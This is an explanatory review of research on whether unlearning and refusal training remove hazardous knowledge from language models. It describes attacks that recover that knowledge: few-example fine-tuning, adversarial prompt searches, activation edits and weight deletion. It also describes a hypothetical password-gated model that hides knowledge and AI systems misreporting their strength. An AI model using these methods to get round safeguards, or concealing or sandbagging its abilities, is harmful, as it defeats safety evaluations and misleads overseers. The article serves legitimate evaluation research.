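# Latent capabilities that remain in a model's weights after unlearning or refusal training

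## Weights, behaviour and the difference between hiding a skill and removing it

A latent capability is an ability that a language model does not show when people test or use it, but that returns with a little further training, faster than the model could have learned it from scratch. Researchers have found latent capabilities mostly in models that developers had trained to refuse certain requests or to "forget" dangerous knowledge, so that the models would be less useful to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, for example. Researchers have to test whether such training removes the knowledge or only stops the model from showing it.

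Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly. A version that had gone through a procedure meant to erase this knowledge scored 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then trained this second version on five examples of the material it was supposed to have lost, and its score rose to 62.4%, their best result with so few examples. Five examples cannot contain the answers to the roughly 400 additional questions it now got right, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already.

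### What training puts into a model

A language model is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a probability for every possible next word. The numbers that define this calculation are the model's weights, and Zephyr has about seven billion of them. Pretraining sets these weights. A computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, geography, some virology and much else, none of it labelled.

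Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find a single fact in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. Developers can instead train a new model from the start on data without the unwanted material. For large models this is often prohibitively expensive, and the new model may still work out some of the missing content from the remaining data.

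So developers usually adjust the finished model. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on a small dataset, starting from the pretrained weights. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the right reply to a harmful request is to decline. Users often get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. Unlearning was meant to be more robust. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that, ideally, the unwanted behaviour should not return when people try to extract it, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, or after small amounts of fine-tuning. In Zephyr, it returned after a small amount of fine-tuning.

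Unlearning methods work from two collections of text, a forget set that the method should erase and a retain set that it should leave intact. Most of them belong to one of three families:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, pushing the loss up there, usually with ordinary training on the retain set alongside. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined objective as Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain), where α sets how much the retained material counts.
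- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method in the Zephyr case, scrambles the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. It trains the model so that text from the forget set sends those numbers towards a fixed random direction, while text from the retain set leaves them where they were.
- Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, comes from methods that teach a model to prefer one answer over another. It keeps only the bad half of each pair and trains the model to make those answers less likely.

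None of these procedures includes a step that checks whether the information has gone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that gradient methods do not guarantee complete removal. RMU probably hides knowledge without removing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random direction floods the model with noise, which obscures its access to the knowledge.

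The biology test in the Zephyr case is WMDP-Bio, part of a benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. Researchers usually report it next to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 tasks across many subjects, because a method that ruined the model would also reduce its WMDP-Bio score to chance. On MMLU the original Zephyr scored 58.1%, the RMU version 57.1%, and the same version after its five examples 58.0%. General ability hardly changed, while the biology score collapsed and then recovered. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a paper on honesty in unlearned models, states the usual interpretation of WMDP, that a lower score means stronger forgetting. The Zephyr result is a good reason to distrust that interpretation. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is also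 different from being able to make anything.

### Suppression, removal and a test for telling them apart

Suppression is training that stops a model from showing an ability but leaves the underlying information in its weights. Removal eliminates that information from the weights. Either could result in a model that scores at chance on WMDP-Bio.

A model that fails to regain a skill after retraining may simply be damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied a dozen unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then gave nearly all of the resulting models the same modest amount of retraining. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions (biology and cybersecurity averaged). Versions made by gradient ascent regained about one point or less, but their general ability had also collapsed. They also measured how much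 each method changed the weights' sensitivity to the forget set, and they warn that a large change doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because it could equally mean that the method suppressed or rerouted that knowledge.

Deeb and Roger offer an exact criterion for whether unlearning has removed a fact. It uses a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct year) or 1949. One model is trained in our world, and another in an imagined world where the answer is 1949 and every document says so. Both then go through the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removed the fact, the two sets of weights should differ only through the randomness of training, and nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model came from.

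In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Written out, I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)): the uncertainty about the year before anyone looks at the weights, minus the uncertainty that is left afterwards. If both years start out equally likely, H(Y) is one bit. Weights that give the year away leave no uncertainty, so I is one bit. Weights that allow a correct guess three times in four carry about 0.19 bits. Only weights that leave the odds at fifty-fifty carry nothing.

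The criterion concerns what the weights contain, so it is stricter than any test score. If an unlearning procedure taught the model to give the wrong year every time, its accuracy on the question would be zero, but the weights would still hold the full bit, since anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the answers back. Roger discusses a similar case in the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), a plain-language companion to the paper. A commenter had suggested that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a Harry-Potter-shaped hole that a little fine-tuning would quickly fill, so fast recovery would not show that the knowledge had remained. Roger replied that an attacker, or the model itself, might be able to use such a hole to get the answers. The criterion supports Roger, because if the shape of the hole depends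 on the facts, the weights still carry information about them. But the commenter has a point when the facts are related, because the fine-tuning examples may then teach the model the rest.

Deeb and Roger use an approximate test for whether information remains in a model's weights after unlearning. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that the first set does not help it guess. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. A high score is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was gone. For example, the discussion under Roger's post includes a hypothetical model that resists fine-tuning and recalls the hazardous material only when the prompt contains a password. Such a model would score low on the test even though the information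 was still in its weights.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removing all the information, since making it hard enough to reach might be sufficient, but they worry that people tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach. Their test also suits separate facts better than skills. Learning some programming helps with the rest of programming, so there is no clean way to train on one half and test on the other. Roger thinks the approach extends further than this suggests, because most skills rely on particular pieces of knowledge (writing Python requires knowing its syntax). That seems plausible for some skills and unproven for most.

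### Will it, can it, could it

When people argue about what a model "can do", they often mean different things. Some mean what it does in ordinary use, some mean what it can do when asked in the best possible way, and others mean what it could do after a little more training. Deeb and Roger sort earlier evaluations in a similar way, by whether they measure how often information slips out in regular use (direct prompting), whether some attack works (a battery of jailbreaks), or whether the information is still present to recover (fine-tuning).

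The Zephyr experiments measured both "can" and "could". For "can", Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find text that raised the score when placed before the test questions, leaving the weights unchanged. For "could", they used the five examples. They also tested a version of Zephyr that had gone through a form of refusal training on the same biology material.

| Zephyr-7B after… | Will it? (plain test) | Can it? (best text found) | Could it? (five examples) |
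|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 49.0% | 57.3% |

The baseline is the original model's 64.4%. On the plain test, the unlearning methods did no better than refusal training, and the RMU model, made with a method designed for unlearning, recovered the most accuracy. NPO looks the most durable, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, so some of its apparent strength may be general damage to the model. The first column overstates what a model will answer, because the researchers took the option with the highest probability even where the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

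The first two columns both describe demonstrated performance, meaning what a model does while its weights stay fixed. Evaluators call the effort to get from the first to the second "elicitation". Even after thorough elicitation, a poor result leaves the third question open. The word "could" also needs care, because enough training will teach almost any model almost anything. The answer is evidence about the original weights only when the training was too short, or had too little content, to teach the ability from nothing.

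### The quarrel over the word "unlearning"

The field's vocabulary makes these distinctions harder to keep. In *Position*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" is overused and should mean only deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained without that data. The methods in the table don't meet this definition. Yoon, Jun and No class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and refusal training as a matter of policy. In their view, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability.

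They argue that the label matters because it determines what researchers measure. Many benchmarks count a failure to answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses everything does very well on them, even where a model retrained without the data would still answer some questions correctly using what it learned from other sources. They give the example of a developer who trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics problems without permission and must then undo the training. The model could refuse all the original problems and still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on them.

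Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) identify the same confusion in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but assign the words the other way round. They call the deletion of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. They compare an unlearned model with one that never saw any instance of the concept. A claim to have "unlearned" something can therefore have opposite meanings, depending on whose definition the writer follows. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided each qualifier has a stated guarantee and a comparison model. This seems the most likely outcome, given how settled the loose usage is.

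Deleting data can also fail to remove the information it contains. If the forget set holds one encyclopedia article on the World Health Organization and a hundred other documents give its founding year, perfect deletion, as Yoon and colleagues define it, leaves the year in the weights, and the mutual information does not fall at all. It is safest to use "unlearning" for the procedure and to ask separately whether it suppressed or removed the information.

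The gap between the columns of the table also matters outside safety testing, when AI systems or their owners bargain under threat of conflict and each side may gain from misreporting its strength. A system or its owners can influence its test results much more easily than they can control which skills return after retraining on a few examples, at least if they have not planned for that check. Learning anything from the weights requires access to them, and then retraining or examining them. The question is whether this gives a more reliable measure of an agent's strength than the performance it chooses to give.

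## Fine-tuning experiments that bring back unlearned knowledge

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so it is hard to use as a test of what the model already contains. If an unlearned model answers biology questions correctly after further training, the answers may have been in its weights all along, or it may have learned them from the new material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example. Earlier researchers had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books to see whether its knowledge of the series would return, but those books contained the answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

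Fine-tuning may re-teach the knowledge instead of recovering it. One reply to this objection is to retrain very briefly or on only a few examples. Deeb and Roger point out that the tester then has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how much training a model without the information would have needed to give the same answers. A developer could also defeat such a test with a method that merely slows fine-tuning.

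### Retraining on facts that do not help with one another

Deeb and Roger's test avoids the problem because its facts are independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. The researchers make a model unlearn the answers to 785 multiple-choice questions about such facts, retrain it on 628 of the questions, and test it on the other 157. The unlearning blocks both groups in the same way, so training on one group can lift the block from the other. The 628 training questions contain no answers to the 157, so a correct answer on the test has to come from the weights or from a lucky guess.

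The standard hazardous-knowledge questions overlap, and one pair asked about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee in nearly the same words. To make the facts independent, Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785, though they acknowledge that most of the discarded questions were fine. They built three more collections from the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into broad subject categories, and invented people with random years of birth. In every case they unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested in multiple-choice form, because a method that only disrupts one phrasing of a fact has not removed the fact.

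They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent balanced by training on the retain set, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their main results cover only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. For the three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out questions back close to its original level. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a recovery rate:

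recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They also retrain the original model, so any benefit from practising the question format affects both numbers in the ratio. The figure given earlier is this ratio, which was at least 88% for every method.

Formally, Deeb and Roger treat unlearning as a contest between a developer and an attacker. If T is the group of facts that the attacker has, V the held-out group, θ the original weights and U an unlearning method, the best method is

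U* = argmin over U of [ max over attacks of E( accuracy on V after Attack_T(U(θ)) ) ]

The best unlearning method leaves the least knowledge for the most effective attack to recover, averaged over different ways of splitting the facts. Deeb and Roger tried only one main attack, retraining, so their results are a lower bound on the knowledge left in the weights, and a better attack might recover more.

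### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

The recovery rate gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a model with nothing left in its weights would still get about 25% by chance and have a recovery rate of 36% (25 ÷ 70). To see how much knowledge came back, one has to subtract the 25 points from both sides:

corrected recovery = (accuracy of unlearned model after retraining − 25%) ÷ (accuracy of original model after retraining − 25%)

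The size of the correction depends on how well the original model did. These are the values for a recovery rate of 88%:

| Original model's accuracy | Unlearned model's accuracy | Share of the gap above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 76% |
| 70% | 61.6% | 81% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 83% |

If the original model scores 70%, "88% recovered" means that about four fifths of the knowledge came back after correcting for guessing. The correction does not change the conclusion about pretrained facts, but it matters much more for low recovery rates, where guessing can account for most of the score.

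Chance, which is 25%, may be slightly too low a baseline for judging the birthday results. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the invented birthdays, and its highest score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. Part of the excess over 25% is probably luck, because they kept the best result from a number of runs and reported a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. Keeping the best result raises the scores of all the retrained models in the same way, so 31.2% is a fairer baseline than 25%. The same control for pretrained facts would require a model that never learned them in pretraining.

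### Facts that the researchers had added themselves

For the birthdays, the recovery rate dropped below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU, as it had for pretrained facts. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger trained a model to 98% accuracy on the birthdays. If the original model here scored about as well, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, barely above the 31.2% of a model that never knew the birthdays. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers may have removed most of the information, or they may have hidden it where this attack could not reach.

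Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. This is a guess, because they had only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can erase them. If these facts are easier to erase than facts from pretraining, the benchmarks make the methods look better than they are.

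In an early draft, Deeb and Roger reported that retraining recovered the birthdays as well. A reviewer asked whether any names appeared twice in the dataset, and a few did, with different birthdays. Once the researchers replaced the duplicates, the recovery after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers mostly disappeared, which reversed their conclusion.

A fine-tuning test for hidden knowledge should also succeed when the knowledge is definitely still in the weights. To check this, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a network's layers, leaving the second half untouched, and then ran unlearning on the second half only, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. They also made the hiding as selective as they could by requiring the model to forget some people's birthdays while remembering others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and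 stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The unlearning had taken many attempts to get working, but the recovery did not need repeated trials.

Stronger unlearning did not help much either. On the dates of historical events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates. They also tested RepNoise, which other researchers designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a more thorough search for effective training settings, they reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. They expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because unblocking one fact would not unblock the others.

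### Five hazardous examples, or ten ordinary ones

In their experiments on Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues fine-tune on very little data, which is a different way to address the objection that fine-tuning re-teaches the knowledge. Unlike Deeb and Roger, they also compare unlearning with refusal training.

For the refusal baseline, Łucki and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. They had GPT-4 write questions based on scientific papers. For hazardous topics, they trained the model to prefer one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer, and for harmless topics they reversed the preference. They then fine-tuned the DPO model and the two unlearned models on either five examples from the forget set or ten from the retain set, which covers general biology and does not overlap with the hazardous material. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores, with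 the percentage of the lost score that fine-tuning restored in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%, so the figure for RMU is (62.4 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9) = 94%.

| Zephyr-7B after… | Before retraining | After five hazardous examples | After ten general-biology examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% (94%) | 61.6% (92%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% (51%) | 52.7% (66%) |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.3% (81%) | 57.0% (80%) |

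Both kinds of retraining restored a larger share of the lost performance for RMU than for refusal training, so RMU protected less well against someone who can change the weights. NPO resisted retraining better, but it also reduced general ability, as described above. The DPO model lost even more on MMLU, about eight points, so general damage may also explain some of its lower recovery.

The right-hand column is stronger evidence against re-teaching, because ten passages of general biology are even less likely to contain the answers than five hazardous examples. Łucki and colleagues call this data "unrelated", but it comes from the same field as the test. With 1,000 general biology examples, all three models recovered fully. Re-teaching is a more plausible explanation at that size, since this material may help a model work out some of the answers. The cybersecurity results are similar, but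 the original model scored only 42.6% on those questions, so there was less knowledge to remove and recover.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

The 2024 experiments covered a handful of unlearning methods and left open whether newer ones would do better. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model at different stages, and they added one publicly released model for a total of 65. They then tried eleven attacks on each model. Five attacks changed only the prompt text, and six altered the weights or activations.

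The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from each of five methods. Representation rerouting, which diverts the model's activations on hazardous text, and erasure of language memory (ELM) are newer designs. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) was designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning. The last column gives a score for longer written answers, which reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

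| Llama 3 8B after… | WMDP-Bio, plain test | After best prompt attack | After best attack on weights or activations | Written answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

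Before fine-tuning, models treated with representation rerouting or ELM scored near chance on the knowledge targeted for unlearning and lost hardly any general ability, but fine-tuning brought the knowledge back in both cases. Every fine-tuning run used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

Che and colleagues did not use independent facts, so their retraining may have retaught some of the answers. The top row of the table suggests that it retaught few. The best attack on the original model's weights or activations raised its score by one point, although the model had 30 points left to gain. If the retraining data had taught many of the answers, the original model should have improved too.

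TAR is the exception, and Che and colleagues give it little credit because the model had become so poor at writing. Its uncorrected recovery rate of 51% (36 ÷ 71) overstates how much knowledge came back, because some correct answers are guesses. Subtracting chance from both scores gives 24%. Even that small recovery does not prove that TAR removed the rest, since a broken model is hard to retrain. Loss of fluency is not enough to prevent recovery, though. The gradient-ascent model wrote about as badly as TAR, and its score on the hazardous questions still rose from 25% to 67%. By contrast, Ataee and Triantafillou found that gradient-ascent versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained almost nothing, so recovery seems to depend a good deal on how far a developer takes the method.

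### Which training data brings knowledge back

By 2026, researchers considered it established that fine-tuning reverses most unlearning, and had begun asking why it can do so even with data that contains none of the answers.

Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that retraining a model on related text can bring back knowledge it has unlearned. In one experiment they trained a model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The retrained model could again name Hermione Granger when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. They repeated the experiment with invented authors, leaving one book title per author out of the retraining text. In both experiments the missing words returned more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often if it had gone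 further. Longer retraining did not always raise the success rate, and with the invented authors it eventually lowered it.

Hu and colleagues use a small artificial example to explain how fine-tuning can bring back unlearned knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" came up repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared after it. As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark". After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair 100% of the time if the original lists had contained it seven times, 23% of the time if they had contained it three times, and never if they had contained it once. Hu and colleagues infer that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the associations between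 words in place, so making one word likely again also raises the probability of the other.

Retraining on lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of English women's names restored it 20% of the time and gibberish 9% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that related text works better. But a list of women's names resembles the forgotten lists in both form and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which matters.

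*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examines BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining data into high, medium and low relevance. BLUR's designers had found that more relevant data recovered more unlearned knowledge. But some of the more relevant datasets were also larger, and because the designers trained for a fixed number of passes through each dataset, larger sets got more training. The score also rose and fell during retraining, so measuring it at one fixed point could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same amount of training and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

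There is a weakness in this comparison, because it measures recovery by how many words the answer shares, in order, with the original model's answer. A model that has only recovered its fluency could gain on that measure without recovering any facts. The second experiment in the same paper is harder to fault. It used 200 invented authors, and after unlearning ten of them, Yoon and colleagues tested whether the model could give an author's full name from details such as place and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the whole name exactly, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. They compared two kinds of retraining data:

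- Questions about the forgotten authors that did not ask for their names, such as where a named author was born.
- Questions with the same wording as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in…") about other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

The second set shared only its form with the test, but it consistently brought back more names. After one level of gradient-ascent unlearning, it brought back names within a few steps of retraining, while the first set brought back none however long the retraining went on. This happened even though the questions in the first set contained the forgotten names, sometimes next to the author's birthplace. Yoon and colleagues also found that questions of the same form were closer to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representations, and that training on either changed the weights in a similar direction.

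This account fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Deeb and Roger both retrained and tested their models on multiple-choice questions. In their MMLU experiment, the retraining and test questions came from different subject categories and shared little more than the format. Łucki and colleagues also put the retraining data for their NPO and DPO models into multiple-choice form. These models did more than relearn how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the model that had never been trained on the birthdays got the same retraining and stayed at 31.2%. The form of the retraining data seems to affect how easily retraining restores access to the answers, but the answers still have to be in the weights.

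Yoon and colleagues base a defence on this finding. When a forget set is uniformly worded, they rephrase it in many ways before unlearning, and they report that this speeds up unlearning and suppresses the recovery. Their main evidence comes from facts about invented authors that a model learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that such facts are easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. The defence needs to be tested on pretrained knowledge before anyone relies on it to remove dangerous biology from a model.

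The choice of fine-tuning text affects how well unlearned knowledge is recovered. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) retrained models on equal amounts of three kinds of data: the forget set itself, related material from the retain set, and unrelated text. The forget set restored performance fastest, and the other two worked more slowly. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text resembled some of the prompt attacks in which models it worked on and how well, while fine-tuning on biology papers resembled none of the other attacks. So a tester who retrains a model on unrelated text and sees no recovery has learned little, because the same model might recover quickly with data of a different form or from the same field as the unlearned knowledge.

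### Whether anything except retraining works

Łucki and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge in several ways without training on any text, which is the best answer to the objection that fine-tuning supplies the knowledge itself. They removed certain patterns from the RMU model's activations while it ran, which raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. They had used the original model to find those patterns, and without it their best result was 54.6%. Deleting between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights, with no further training, cannot teach a model biology, yet it raised all three models' scores by at least ten points and took the RMU model to 54.0%. The NPO model was again the most resistant, reaching 45.1% after the change to its activations and 40.4% after the deletion.

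Xu and colleagues report that, for one group of models, only fine-tuning reliably restored the performance lost in unlearning. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, storing the weights at lower precision, and putting five examples from the forget set into the prompt all failed on these models.

The two results are about models in different states. To describe these, Xu and colleagues measure performance E three times: with the original weights θ₀, with the weights after unlearning θᵤ, and with the weights after relearning θᵣ. For any set of tasks they calculate

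Δᵤ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵤ), the performance lost through unlearning

Δᵣ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ), the loss that is still there after relearning

Xu and colleagues call forgetting "catastrophic" if Δᵤ is large on the retain set as well as the forget set, and "reversible" if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero. Their four other methods failed on models whose forgetting was both catastrophic and reversible, meaning models that had stopped working in general. Most of these models had been through a long series of unlearning requests. Xu and colleagues argue that a method that barely changes the weights cannot repair this kind of collapse. The models that Łucki and colleagues attacked still had most of their general ability, so they could respond to a well-chosen prompt in a way that a collapsed model cannot.

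A failed prompt attack is also weak evidence in general, because the result depends so much on the effort behind the attack. The designers of RMU had reported that a standard automated search for jailbreak prompts did not work against it, but Łucki and colleagues reached the 53.9% mentioned earlier with a version of the search adapted to the way RMU works. Fine-tuning is a more dependable check. For 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute added its own unpublished prompt attacks, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning tests therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract, so a developer has a reason to run them even if it plans to release a model only through a chat interface.

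For single unlearning requests, Xu and colleagues got results similar to those in the 2024 papers. The original Yi-6B, another small open-weight model, had an accuracy of 78.9% on the forget set. A version of gradient ascent that tries to preserve the model's other behaviour reduced this to between 66% and 71%, depending on its strength, and retraining brought it back to about 77%. But Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the whole forget set, which could have taught it the forgotten information again, so these numbers cannot show that the information had stayed in the weights.

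Xu and colleagues retrained on the whole forget set, so their failures to recover knowledge are more informative than their successes. After some of the heavier series of unlearning requests, models remained bad at everything even after retraining and were useless. Developers want a model to permanently lose the target knowledge and keep the rest, which Xu and colleagues found exceptionally hard to achieve. They report one case that seems to qualify, but call it only "seemingly irreversible".

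### Whether the recovered answers are real

Most of these experiments measure accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A model could pick the right letter and still be unable to explain anything, and the experiments on RMU suggest this happens. The RMU model produces gibberish when a prompt touches on hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that made it converse normally again, but its answers were then often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that did best on the multiple-choice test did not necessarily restore normal conversation. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap after fine-tuning, when an RMU model recovered multiple-choice answers but could not complete sentences on the same subject. The information was evidently still in the weights in some form, but a person seeking useful instructions from this model would have got little from it.

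Results for other methods are less reassuring. Hu and colleagues took 70 WMDP questions, removed the answer options, and had a language model grade the free-text answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67 and NPO lowered it to 1, but retraining on general, publicly available information raised these to 5.2 and 5.08 respectively. They had checked that the retraining text contained no direct answers to the test questions. The grade reflects how relevant and good an answer looks to the grading model, so a fluent wrong answer could score fairly well. The scores show that the retrained models were again writing on-topic answers of about the original quality, but they are weaker evidence that the content was correct.

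Grading is less of a problem when an answer is either exactly right or wrong. If a model gives the full name of an invented author after retraining that covered only other authors, there is little doubt that the name came from its weights, because no one could guess it. Deeb and Roger's results on held-out dates are almost as convincing, after allowing for lucky guesses. But these are single facts, and none of these experiments tested whether a retrained model could use many such facts together in a long task, which a multiple-choice score cannot show.

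## What refusal training leaves in released models

Unlearning methods target the knowledge that a developer wants gone, even if most of them miss it. Refusal training targets the decision to answer. The training data mixes harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and ordinary requests with good answers. In its simplest form the loss is

Loss = −E_harmful[ log p(refusal | request) ] − E_ordinary[ log p(good answer | request) ]

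where p is the probability that the model gives to a reply and E is an average over the examples. Take two models that decline every harmful request, one of which knows a lot of virology and the other none. The first term is the same for both. The second term is better for the model that knows virology, because harmless questions about vaccines and infections draw on much of the same knowledge. The objective never penalises knowing, and part of it rewards knowing.

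Preference methods such as DPO can make the correct answer less likely while making the refusal more likely. This probably explains why the DPO version of Zephyr did so badly on the plain biology test.

Refusal training can also use very little data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on only 256 safety examples complied with 2% to 6% of harmful requests. So few examples seem unlikely to overwrite what a model learned about biology in pretraining, but they do affect which requests it refuses. After training on 256 bare refusal statements, the model answered 48% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test that includes questions that only sound dangerous. With 2,048 bare refusals, it answered 16%. After training on 256 replies that gave a reason without the refusal statement, it answered 71%.

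### How few examples weaken refusal

Later papers cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) for the findings that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can make a refusal-trained model comply, and that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken its refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the second finding, reporting that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of questions and answers.

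In a similar experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions. They tested each model on 440 unsafe requests, and the share it fulfilled rose substantially in every case. General-purpose questions and answers are unlikely to teach a model how to fulfil unsafe requests, so the models must have had most of the ability already. When they instead fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the share rose far less. They conclude that the newness of the material causes the effect and that the mechanics of fine-tuning matter little.

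Their measurements are also noisy. One Llama model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending only on the random seed used in training. Fulfilling a request also doesn't always mean producing something harmful. In at least one case, a reply counted as fulfilling a request for hate speech even though it was essentially harmless.

Recent work still finds that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's refusal training. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned refusal-trained models on ten synthetic harmful examples and measured refusals on three sets of harmful requests. Afterwards, Gemma-2-9B refused between 26% and 33% of the requests, and Llama-3.1-8B between 25% and 31%. The paper's main contribution is a fine-tuning method that protects refusals. Models fine-tuned this way refused at least 97%, and Asif and Amiri consider them comparable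 to the original models. The paper shows that refusal collapsed without this protection, but its main comparison of maths and reasoning scores covers only fine-tuned models, so it provides little evidence about whether ability survived.

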